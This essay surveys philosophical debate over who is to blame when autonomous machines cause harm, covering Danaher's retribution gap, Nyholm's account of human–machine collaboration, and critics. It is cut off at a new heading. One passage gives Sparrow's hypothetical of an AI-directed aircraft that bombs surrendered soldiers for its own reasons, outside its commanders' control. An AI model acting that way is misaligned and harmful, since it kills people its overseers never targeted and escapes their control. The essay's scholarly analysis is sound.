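# Danaher's retribution gap and Nyholm's human–robot collaboration: who can be blamed when a machine does harm

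## Background: responsibility, punishment and machines that act without direct control

Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the early 2000s about who is responsible when a machine injures someone and no human was directly controlling it. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm. In ordinary cases nobody needs to tell these relations apart. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) gives the example of a drunk driver who runs into a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, pays compensation and goes to jail.

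Danaher distinguishes causal responsibility, moral responsibility and liability. Causal responsibility is the link between what someone did and what happened, as when a driver's car strikes a pedestrian. The driver is also morally responsible if it is fitting to blame them, which depends on whether they had the right mental capacities and were using them at the time. A driver who crashed because of a first, unforeseeable seizure would have injured the pedestrian without being to blame. Liability is what a person has to bear as a result of being responsible. Danaher treats moral and legal responsibility together, though he grants that they can differ.

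Liability to compensate means having to make good the victim's loss, and it belongs mainly to civil law. Liability to punishment means having to suffer some harm, along with public condemnation, for a wrong, and it belongs mainly to criminal law. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian faces both, and paying the pedestrian does not cancel the jail term.

The scheme goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts his example of a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. "Responsible" has a different meaning each time. The captain's responsibility for the passengers' safety was a duty that came with his job, which Hart called role-responsibility, and he had it before anything went wrong. People who make or own machines can also have such duties without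 having done anything that deserves blame.

### Autonomous power

A machine complicates this picture only if it does things that no human has told it to do. To describe how far a machine can do so, Danaher borrows the term "autonomous power" from the computer scientist Thomas Hellström. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) defines it as the "amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions" that an agent can perform by itself.

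Hellström wanted a finer measure than autonomy alone, because a landmine passes the usual tests for autonomy. Once buried, it senses its surroundings and acts on them without human help. But it has only one action (exploding), one kind of input (whether the trigger is pressed) and one rule connecting them. Hellström therefore calls the landmine fully autonomous but low in autonomous power.

A remotely piloted drone can do far more than a landmine, but it is also at the bottom of the scale because a human operator decides when to fire. Hellström rates remotely operated machines low, and Danaher says that such drones have no autonomous power at all. Hellström puts the Phalanx higher. It is a gun system on warships that, in automatic mode, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator. Danaher adds the self-driving car, which can brake, turn and accelerate in many settings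 with nobody at the controls. The scale does not measure danger, since an ordinary bomb scores low on it and Hellström expects robot vacuum cleaners to score high.

If a drone operator knowingly fires on a family's house, the different kinds of responsibility still all fall on a human being. The operator caused the deaths using the drone, much as the drunk driver caused the injury using the car, and is open to blame and punishment for them. The case is harder when a self-driving car's software selects a swerve that injures a pedestrian. The car caused the injury, but on Danaher's view it lacks the moral capacities that blame requires, and its makers may neither have chosen that manoeuvre nor foreseen it. The makers are still causes in the loose sense that there would have been no crash without them, but in that sense whoever sold the drunk driver a car was also a cause of the injury that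 driver caused.

Hellström proposes that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more willing people will be to hold the robot itself morally responsible. Danaher is more concerned with the humans behind the robot, whose connection to the harm weakens as the robot's power grows.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which predates Danaher's paper, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle well. The maker specifies what the machine will do, an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, and the maker is responsible if it behaves otherwise. This arrangement fails for a learning machine because its rules change while it runs. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that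 records how the ground looks and how hard it is to cross, steers by that record, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover's decision was based on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias does not think that is realistic.

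In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies the problem to war. He imagines that an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no fault in its targeting and for reasons of its own, and he asks who should stand trial. The programmers could neither predict nor control the choice, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left their care. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but if it really picks its own targets, the officer's orders did not determine whom it would kill. Sparrow argues that we could punish the machine itself only if we could make it suffer in a way that we took seriously, and that no machine in prospect meets this condition. His closest human comparison is the child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too young to answer for a killing. Sparrow holds that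 a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow's question is plainly about guilt, but Matthias's is harder to classify. Danaher reads Matthias as worried mainly about who will pay for what robots do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, read the same paper as a warning about culpability, the risk that nobody will be a legitimate target of blame. The paper partly supports both readings, because Matthias says early on that the discussion will mostly treat moral responsibility and legal liability together. Matthias mentions resentment and censure, but also the money lost when a learning elevator strands an executive for half an hour before a meeting. Treating responsibility and liability together hides a practical difference, since lawmakers have good tools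 for getting victims paid and much poorer ones for finding someone who deserves blame.

### Paying the victim

A compensation gap is a case in which nobody can be made to pay the victim under existing rules. Danaher, drawing on the law professor Ryan Calo, explains how machines might create one. A victim who sues typically has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached the standard of care. The duty is easier to prove, since courts have long held that manufacturers owe one to the people who consume their products. But many legal tests for whether the standard was breached depend on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. A machine that learns may do things its maker could not foresee, in which case the maker owes the victim nothing.

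Lawmakers can close this gap by changing the rules. Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm its product does whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for what another did, as employers do for wrongs their employees commit at work. Danaher thinks that a combination of the two could close the gap, or that a social insurance fund could pay victims instead. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) describes a more detailed version of the insurance idea, proposed by the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. They would have everyone who uses an automated car contribute through compulsory insurance or a tax. They reason that all users impose the same risk, and that only bad luck separates those whose cars hit someone from the rest.

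An accident lawyer would find this familiar. Matthias notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that were no particular person's fault. People could still argue about questions such as how much makers should pay and whether paying would discourage them from building safer cars, but these are arguments about who can best bear the cost.

Such schemes work because a payment repairs the victim's loss equally well whoever makes it, but punishment does not transfer in that way. The drunk driver's mother can settle the debt by paying the pedestrian's damages, but no court should let her serve the jail term, because the person who deserved it would escape punishment. Strict liability doesn't help either, because it compensates victims regardless of whether the payer did anything wrong, which a court has to consider in order to punish someone justly.

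Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related complaint about lawyers and policymakers who hope to deal with AI by revising liability rules. They argue that some underrate the need for humans to remain morally responsible for what AI systems do, while others see the need but never explain how moral and social practices should change along with the law. They also point out that publicly blaming a wrongdoer can compensate a victim symbolically, which an insurance payout presumably does less well. Nyholm likewise thinks many people who want to see someone punished would find a tax or compulsory insurance a poor substitute.

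### Deserving punishment

The word "retribution" once had more to do with payment than it does now. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), following Didier Fassin, traced the Latin root to the idea that a tribe whose members harmed another tribe had to pay compensation to keep the peace. In modern philosophy the core idea is deserved punishment, and retributivism is the theory that desert justifies punishing people.

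The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, as revised in November 2026, defines retributivism by three claims. First, people who culpably commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, deserve to suffer punishment in proportion to what they did. Second, giving them that punishment is right or good in itself. Third, nobody may punish people who do not deserve it, or punish wrongdoers more than they deserve. Philosophers often divide punishment into censure and "hard treatment", meaning hardship that the punisher imposes on purpose. A damages payment can hurt as much as a fine, but it is not punishment, because its purpose is to repair a loss.

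To illustrate the second claim, the entry describes a convicted rapist who can no longer commit violent crimes because of an illness. A judge could secretly send him to a pleasant tropical island and publish staged footage of him in prison clothes, which would deter others as well as a real sentence would. Many people think this would be unjust. Retributivists take that reaction as evidence that wrongdoers should get what they deserve even when punishing them does no further good. Critics reply that the reaction may be a desire for revenge that we have no reason to trust. Some also doubt that humans have the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, and others find it repugnant to count anyone's suffering as a good.

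The third claim matters just as much when a machine has done the harm. A family whose child is killed by a driverless car may badly want to see someone imprisoned. For a retributivist, that wish does not justify punishing whichever engineer is easiest to blame, because a person must deserve punishment through their own fault.

That fault is called culpability. Danaher, following the legal philosopher Michael Moore, counts people as culpable if they intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent. Roughly, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Negligence is gross when the failure is extreme. The drunk driver did not mean to hit anybody, but driving drunk was reckless, and that is enough for what Danaher calls retributive blame, which holds that a person deserves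 punishment in proportion to the wrong.

Danaher does not count mere negligence as grounds for punishment. On this standard, a programmer who misses a fault that a careful colleague would have caught may owe the victim money but does not deserve punishment. Philosophers disagree about whether negligent acts should ever be punished, and the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites theorists on both sides. The choice of standard matters greatly for machines, because the people who design and test them are far more likely to be careless than malicious. More of these people will be culpable if ordinary carelessness is enough, and often none may be if the standard requires recklessness or worse.

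Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, argued in 2016 that when robots cause harm, people will want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch the retribution gap. Nyholm, a philosopher then at Eindhoven University of Technology, replied in 2017 that machines such as automated cars act under human direction, so humans are responsible for what the machines do. The question between them is whether a human who is responsible in Nyholm's sense also deserves punishment.

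## Danaher: people will want someone punished and nobody will deserve it

Danaher makes the case for a retribution gap in six steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look to attach retributive blame to that agent, or to another agent they think is responsible for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think this is the right thing to do. (Premise)
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more moral harms. (Premise)
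3. People will therefore look to blame robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them, for those harms. (Conclusion from 1 and 2)
4. Neither the robots nor the people behind them will be appropriate subjects of retributive blame. (Premise)
5. If people are looking for someone to blame and there is no appropriate subject, there is a retribution gap. (Premise)
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap. (Conclusion from 3, 4 and 5)

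Step 2 needs the least defence. Danaher mentions a 2015 news report that a robot had killed a worker at a German car plant, and he expects more such cases. Robots may well be safer than the people they replace, and self-driving cars could make the roads safer overall. But the premise is only about harm that robots cause, and even a low accident rate will produce more of it if robots do far more things. Danaher also doubts that anyone could build a robot that never did wrong, because people disagree about what is right and a robot that follows a moral rule literally will meet exceptions that nobody foresaw.

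### Why people will want to punish someone

Danaher offers three kinds of evidence for the psychological half of step 1. One is that people tend to see agents behind events. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", which responds when something moves in a way that inertia does not explain. Some researchers use it to explain belief in spirits. A car that swerves with nobody steering would presumably trigger it too.

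People also like to punish. Anthropologists find punishment and blame in every human society, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Brain studies suggest that punishing activates reward circuits, so it probably feels good.

All of this could be true if people punished to deter others. To show that they punish because they think someone deserves it, Danaher relies on studies by the psychologists Carlsmith and Darley, which suggest that people fit punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and to how blameworthy the wrongdoer was. Their subjects were drawn to evidence about what the wrongdoer deserved and found retributive theories easier to understand than others. They were unlikely to support alternatives such as restorative justice, in which offenders make amends, unless these included some retribution. People who said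 they favoured deterrence often favoured retribution in practice.

The findings on desert support Danaher's argument less than they seem to. If people punish in proportion to blame, someone who learns that nobody was to blame for a robot's swerve should stop wanting punishment, just as few people would want to jail a driver who had an unforeseeable seizure. The gap will last only if people still want punishment after learning that nobody was to blame. Danaher says his argument does not depend on people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, but that habit may matter more than he allows, because it could explain why victims go on feeling that someone did this to them. Later experiments, such as those in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), have examined how people assign blame when artificial agents are involved.

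### Why nobody will deserve it

In step 4, Danaher accepts that a robot or its makers may sometimes deserve blame. He claims only that this becomes harder to show as robots gain autonomous power.

Danaher first considers whether the robots themselves could be culpable. Culpability depends on an agent's state of mind, and philosophers have long disputed whether a programmed system could have real beliefs and desires, or only states that we call by those names for convenience. Danaher adds that AI works best when its designers do not copy the human mind. His examples are chess computers and facial recognition programs, which can be very good at reaching a goal without anything like an intention or a sense of right and wrong. Today's language models fit this description less well because they can discuss moral reasons at length, though that doesn't show that they care about those reasons.

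Courts can already convict and punish companies, which are not people, but the usual penalty is a fine or dissolution, and people tend to find that unsatisfying. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not only the banks fined. Danaher expects that people will likewise look past the robot to the humans who made it.

He thinks those humans will often escape blame too. Learning machines, which Matthias already considered unpredictable, become more so when programmers build them from existing packages of code and connect them to other complex software. In such cases the makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Even if they deserve some blame, it may be far too little to match the harm. Suppose forty people worked on the software of a car that killed a pedestrian, and each made a small misjudgement. Each bears only a small share of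 the blame, and combining those shares does not make any of them deserve the sentence for a killing.

Danaher rejects the possible objection that it is reckless to build any highly autonomous machine that might hurt someone. He says we do not consider the makers of other useful devices reckless for this reason, and that it would probably be unfair to punish designers for machine behaviour they could not reasonably have expected.

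But a carmaker may be unable to predict a particular swerve and still know that cars running its software sometimes swerve into people. Recklessness requires knowing about a serious risk, not predicting the particular accident. A drunk driver is reckless even though he doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one. So a machine's makers are not blameless just because it is unpredictable. They must also have kept the known risks reasonably low, and whether they did will vary between companies.

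### A gap between what people want and what is right

Danaher says his argument performs an "awkward dance" between description and moral judgement. In step 1 he describes what people want, although he adds that many philosophers approve. Step 4 is a moral claim about who deserves blame. In step 5 he combines the two and calls the mismatch a gap.

Because of this, a strict retributivist can deny that there is any gap. If a murderer flees abroad and is never caught, a retributivist will see a gap because someone who deserves punishment has not received it. But there is no such person when a robot kills someone and no human was culpable. Danaher concedes the point: "Nobody who deserves punishment is going unpunished." He answers that retributivists should still worry, because people whose wish to punish can't be properly satisfied may punish the innocent, which retributivism forbids.

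This concession makes the retribution gap quite different from Sparrow's gap. Sparrow thought it unjust that nobody could answer for the deaths, while Danaher sees the danger in how people will react when nobody can.

### Blaming the robot, or the boss

People could satisfy their wish for punishment by punishing the machine. Danaher illustrates this with a scene from the BBC sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his car and thrashes it with a branch because it has broken down. If people treated robots like this, they would have someone to punish, or would feel as though they did.

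Some evidence suggests that they might. In a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. People might then blame the maker when a robot is simple and the robot itself when it is sophisticated, so that somebody always takes the blame. But the subjects blamed the robot less if it explained what it was doing, and an earlier study by Hinds and colleagues found that people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Neither a robot's explanations nor its appearance affects whether it is culpable.

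Danaher doubts that this tendency will close the gap. Cars and military drones don't need to look human, and machines like these may do the most harm. Lawmakers could force manufacturers to build robots that people find easy to blame. Danaher concedes that this could give people's wish for punishment an outlet, but objects that they would only be tricking themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. Manufacturers might even welcome this, because people would be angry at the robot rather than at them. That would be worst when the manufacturer really was at fault.

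The other suggestion, which Danaher takes from Hellström, is to borrow the military idea of command responsibility. Senior managers at a company such as Google would answer for what its robots did, much as commanders answer for their troops. This would be a new rule, not a looser reading of recklessness. Danaher thinks it would make companies more careful about what they released and might lead them to build in kill switches. He also thinks managers who knew the rule when they entered the business would be fairer targets for punishment. He accepts that the idea might work, but he sees three problems.

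Danaher's main worry is that courts applying command responsibility can punish people who do not deserve it. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita stood trial for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. His communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing, but the court held him responsible and he was executed. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are more lenient. Under a strict rule for robot companies, an executive who knew nothing of a fault could also be punished unjustly. A lenient rule would spare that executive, but victims would again have nobody to blame. A rule against ignoring warnings would catch some guilty managers, but it would not help in the cases that concern Danaher, where nobody had any warning.

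The rule could also hold back useful machines. If self-driving cars would save lives, then frightening companies out of making them would lead to more deaths. And small groups scattered around the world can now build robots or AI systems together without any clear hierarchy, so it is hard to see who would be punished as their commander.

### Three consequences

Danaher expects some people to look for scapegoats if the gap stays open. They might blame the robot when the company was at fault, or stretch the law on gross negligence to cover a programmer who had done nothing seriously wrong.

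Attacks on self-driving vans in Arizona may be an early example of scapegoating. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian named Elaine Herzberg. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the car to take over if necessary. Later that year the *New York Times* reported that people in a city near Phoenix had thrown rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, notes that these vans belonged to a different company, Waymo, and had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. He finds the case suggestive but says nobody can be certain what motivated the attackers. People who disliked having the vans tested on their streets might have done the same things, so the attacks are weak evidence that a retribution gap causes scapegoating.

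The law may also lose people's trust. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and his colleagues argue that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about which acts deserve punishment and how much. When a legal system departs too far from these intuitions, people trust it less, and some may punish offenders themselves. Danaher worries that courts will look out of touch if robots keep harming people and nobody is ever convicted.

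Some readers will welcome the last consequence Danaher describes. Critics of Robinson reply that intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change. If they are right, a series of harms with no culprit might weaken people's attachment to retribution. Reformers who want criminal law to reduce harm, whether or not wrongdoers get what they deserve, would then have a better chance of being heard.

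These last two predictions depend on opposite assumptions about how easily people's intuitions change. People will lose trust in the courts if their intuitions are hard to change, and will listen to the reformers if they are not. Danaher does not choose between these assumptions. Perhaps both predictions could come true at different times, with a generation of angry victims followed by one that is used to accidents for which nobody is to blame.

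### Does the wish for punishment count for anything?

Kraaijeveld thinks people should not act on the wish to punish at all when there is nobody to blame. He builds on an evolutionary argument by Isaac Wiegman. Wiegman argues, roughly, that when we are angry at a wrongdoer, punishment seems worth carrying out even if it does no good. But anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as deterring them from doing the same thing again. On his argument, we would therefore have this feeling whether or not punishment had any value apart from its effects, so the feeling is not evidence that it has such value.

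This is a debunking argument, which removes a reason for believing something without showing that the belief is false. It would weaken the retributivists' tropical island example, which relies on our outrage at the judge, but it would not affect any other reasons they have for their view.

So Kraaijeveld's argument applies to only a small part of the 2016 paper, the remark in step 1 that many philosophers approve of retribution. It casts doubt on their view to the extent that they base it on intuition. It doesn't challenge the claim that people want retribution, which he calls uncontroversial. He also assumes for the sake of argument that robots and their makers will sometimes be blameless, although he notes that Nyholm disputes this. He observes that people could want punishment and find nobody to blame without any philosopher's theory playing a part. His argument therefore doesn't affect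 Danaher's three consequences, which all follow from what people want, whether or not they are right to want it.

Kraaijeveld proposes a way to deal with the wish to punish someone. Psychologists have found that people can change some automatic reactions by rehearsing an if–then plan, and he suggests one for robots: if I learn that a robot has done harm and cannot find anyone to blame, then I will think that retribution is not the right response. He borrows the method from work on implicit bias and reports no trial of it on people who are angry about a robot. A bereaved parent seems unlikely to have practised it beforehand. The plan also applies only after a person has decided that nobody is to blame, and victims and companies are usually still arguing about whether anyone is.

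Others deny that there is a gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of his reasoning. If we can trace a machine's harm to some human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, there is still no gap, because nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

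That is very close to what Danaher had already conceded to the strict retributivist. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks justice requires a culprit for every death, but it does not remove the retribution gap, which exists when people demand a culprit and there isn't one. A family can put pressure on a prosecutor even if its demand is mistaken.

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, agrees with Danaher, whom he cites, that very often nobody really deserves punishment for the harm that technology does. He also thinks there are often good reasons not to excuse humans, and that someone who is not to blame may sometimes do well to take responsibility anyway. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, explores how we might hold AI systems themselves responsible, but he admits that this would differ from the full responsibility we ascribe to people.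 Holding an AI system responsible in this way would therefore not give a victim's family someone who deserves to suffer.

*Find the Gap*, a paper on AI and responsible agency, accepts his point that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in their knowledge and control, but objects that he never makes clear what justifies these practices. This justification matters most for punishment, because punishment harms people on purpose.

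### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are a good thing. His 2022 paper is about tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. A doctor in that position fails someone whatever they decide, and may feel guilty for years.

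People can pretend that such a choice is not tragic, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or hand it to somebody else. Handing it over usually moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at disturbing material so that other users do not have to, and many find the job traumatic. Danaher argues that a machine, at least as machines are now, could make some of these choices without suffering over them. But people get the full benefit only if they do not then look for a human to carry the guilt, which means accepting a responsibility gap. He adds that they should hand over only tragic choices, and only to systems they have good reason to trust.

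The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that people cannot hand over responsibility for a decision by delegating it to a machine. If hospital managers let a machine divide up their budget, he argues, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to split a disputed field. The farmers may be right to ask, but asking does not make them responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher also thinks that nobody should be blamed much for a tragic choice, so there is less responsibility to lose than Di Nucci supposes.

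Using algorithms can also make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because programmers may have to specify how much each value counts. Danaher replies that designers can sometimes leave the weighing opaque, which may be a kindness. But opacity also makes it harder for a patient to tell a tragic choice from a careless one, and a company could excuse its mistakes by calling them tragic. Danaher wants institutions to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people if things go wrong.

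This is consistent with Danaher's 2016 paper, in which he said that he was not objecting to autonomous robots and that, unlike Matthias and Sparrow, he did not claim the gap urgently needed filling. In the later paper, he returns to his 2016 suggestion that robots might loosen people's attachment to retribution. He writes that machines could be "the disruptive force we need" to stop people blaming whoever has to make a tragic choice.

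But the gaps he welcomes are only a small share of those he predicted. When a car hits a pedestrian because its software failed to recognise her, for example, there was no moral dilemma to resolve. Even when the choice is tragic, the plan works only if people can accept that nobody is to blame, and the 2016 paper gives reasons to doubt that they will. A family who learn that software denied their father a ventilator may want someone to blame just as much as if a doctor had made the decision, and the easiest targets would be the managers who bought the software.

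## Nyholm: the machine acts under human direction, so humans are responsible

Nyholm starts from two crashes in 2016, after which the companies involved gave different answers about who was responsible. On 14 February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus at low speed in Mountain View, California. Nobody was injured, and Google said for the first time that it bore some of the responsibility. It promised to improve its software's predictions of what large vehicles would do. In May, a Tesla Model S in "Autopilot" mode hit a truck in Florida that its sensors had not detected, killing the Tesla's driver, Josh Brown. Tesla also promised to improve its equipment but said, in a statement Nyholm quotes, that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

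Tesla had some grounds for this. Traffic Technology Today reported that drivers had to acknowledge a notice telling them to "maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle" before they could turn Autopilot on. According to Fortune (2017), the US road safety regulator found no evidence of a defect and said that Brown never braked. But Google's car also had a test driver who could take control, as the news site Rappler reported. Google said it accepted responsibility because "if our car hadn't moved there wouldn't have been a collision". That makes the car a cause of the crash, but the same could be said of the bus.

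Nyholm thinks that both companies' answers can be right, because different people may be in charge of different cars.

### Why a gap needs an independent machine

Matthias and Sparrow both relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict or control a learning machine. Nyholm replies that this alone doesn't remove anyone's responsibility. Suppose you use equipment that you know is dangerous, and it runs on a randomising algorithm, so you can't predict or control what it will do. If it hurts someone, you are responsible because you chose to use it.

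Nyholm concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only if the machine is an independent agent. The machine's own choice would then come between the humans and the harm, much as an adult's choice to commit a crime comes between the adult's parents and the crime.

The example is convincing partly because the user knows the equipment is dangerous and is at fault for switching it on. We can infer less from it about someone who uses an unpredictable machine with good reason to think it is safe.

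Nyholm complains that many writers assume machines are independent. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, for instance, writes that when someone uses an automated car, we can assume all agency passes to the machine. Nyholm prefers the view of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military. In its 2012 report, the board compared machines to soldiers and sailors, none of whom is fully autonomous, and said that humans supervise every machine to some degree.

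### Four kinds of agency

Nyholm assesses how independent these machines are by looking at what they can do, leaving aside whether they have intentions. He describes four kinds of agency, each more demanding than the last.

Basic agency means pursuing a goal in a way that responds to one's surroundings. Nyholm borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a robot that moves around a room, looking for objects of a certain shape and putting them in a bucket. Principled agency also involves following rules about how to pursue one's goals, as a footballer does when trying to score without handling the ball. The footballer's agency is also supervised and deferential if a referee is watching and can stop the game. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them on the basis of principles. Responsible agents treat each other more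 or less as equals who owe one another reasons and can't simply give orders.

An automated car has the first three kinds, though only in traffic. It uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination, and it follows traffic rules. It also defers to someone, either a person in the car who can take over or the engineers who monitor its performance and update it. But it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did or take responsibility for it. A small child is in much the same position, although a child can do far more kinds of things. Nyholm compares them with an adult as follows:

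| | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without it |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act individually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can take part in a collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

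The car and the child differ only in whether they can act individually, and Nyholm's argument depends on this difference.

### Playing with toys and raking leaves

When a child plays with toys because she wants to, Nyholm counts this as individual agency, even if her parents are supervising her. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm says the parent and child are acting together because the parent set the goal, even if the child does most of the work.

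The passenger, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive and which rules it should follow. Nyholm therefore compares the car to the child raking leaves. He says the same of a military robot, because commanding officers set its goals and can stop using it if it performs badly. Both machines have collaborative agency, and humans are in charge of the collaboration.

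Nyholm moves quickly from the claim that human and machine pursue a goal together to the claim that they do together everything the machine does in pursuing it. Suppose the child hits a neighbour with the rake. The parent asked her to clear the leaves, but it would be odd to say that parent and child hit the neighbour together. When a car taking someone to the shop swerves into a pedestrian, that seems closer to the child hitting the neighbour than to her raking the leaves. Nyholm could reply that the parent was supervising and should have stepped in. That may well be true, but the parent would then be responsible for supervising badly, whether or not the two had been acting together.

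### Finding the humans in charge

Nyholm uses a bank robbery to show how responsibility works in such collaborations. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and, unlike the child, is a fully responsible agent.

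He then describes two cars. In the case modelled on Tesla's, a person riding in autopilot mode supervises the car's driving and would take over if necessary. Nyholm says that this person is responsible, as Tesla claimed. In the case modelled on Google's, the car's makers monitor how it drives and regularly update it to match their judgement of how it should perform. Nyholm calls the engineers in this case the main responsibility locus, meaning that responsibility falls mainly on them.

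His two military cases follow the same pattern. If commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it when it fails to achieve them, the officers are responsible. Nyholm compares this to command responsibility, which Danaher considered as a new rule for companies. If designers also keep updating the robot to suit the officers, we have to ask which of them is most responsible. Nyholm thinks there would be a real gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield from nowhere and joined the fighting. But when officers and engineers put it there, he sees no real doubt that they bear significant responsibility.

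These cases fit the idea of supervision less well. A referee can stop a foul while it is happening, but an engineer who updates a car's software next month cannot stop today's crash. The person in the car could in principle stop it, but perhaps not in practice. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite German figures from 2005 to 2009 in which cars had about one accident causing injury every 1.46 million kilometres. If an automated car crashes even less often, its idle user will struggle to stay alert. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to watch the road as long as it prevents accidents, which it may do while the technology is new. Once people typically cannot step in fast enough, they argue, blaming a user for a death is a form of defamation, and it is worse when the state does it. Someone told to supervise a car is therefore responsible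 for its crashes only if they had a real chance to prevent them.

Many cars also serve more than one person. Someone who has bought a car decides where it goes, but the company that updates it decides how it gets there. Nyholm says the car is then collaborating with both, and he doesn't try to settle who is more responsible. He offers five questions to help find out:

- Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
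- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in a better position to observe what it does on the road?
- Who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works?

The same questions apply to military robots. Nyholm adds that responsibility can depend on who owns a machine and on people's roles, as it did for Hart's sea captain.

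In Brown's case, some of the questions point to Brown and others to Tesla. Brown could have stopped the car and was better placed to see the road, but Tesla knew more about how Autopilot worked and had designed how it drove. The questions also leave out anyone not involved with the car. The NTSB, a US transport safety agency, found that the truck driver's failure to give way was part of the probable cause of the crash, but the truck driver was not collaborating with the Tesla.

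Nyholm acknowledges two limits to his account. He doesn't claim to know how to divide responsibility among the humans in a collaboration. He also accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of advanced robots and could no longer stop or update them. But he argues that this worry should not shape our view of machines we do control, and that we should build cars and weapons that we can control.

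### The insurance proposal

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin intend their tax or compulsory insurance for cars whose users cannot be expected to intervene. Each user's payment might depend partly on how far they travel.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also considered making each user answer for their own car's accidents, much as we do with human drivers. Many people drive a little too fast, but we blame the one who kills a child far more than those lucky enough to hit nobody. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends this difference, provided the driver was doing something wrong to begin with. They reply that anyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at some risk, so no driver is entirely without fault. They find it absurd that luck should count for nothing if a driver is faultless but for a great deal if the driver is even slightly at fault. So they would hold users responsible only for the risk that all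 users take, and only financially.

Nyholm objects that this would leave a retribution gap. He accepts Danaher's claim that people who have been harmed want to see some individual punished.

That may be true, but Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin were not trying to satisfy a wish for punishment, and they would think it wrong to do so by blaming a user who had no chance to prevent the crash. Nyholm says that they would not hold manufacturers responsible, but they only want to limit manufacturers' liability so that it doesn't stop companies from developing safer cars. They would still hold manufacturers liable in cases like the Ford Pinto. They say Ford knew the car had major safety defects but sold it anyway because fixing them would have cost too much.

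Nyholm's objection is also a problem for his own account. If an insurance scheme fails because it gives people nobody to punish, it is not enough for him to find a human who is responsible in a sense too weak to justify punishment.

### Do a passenger and a car act together?

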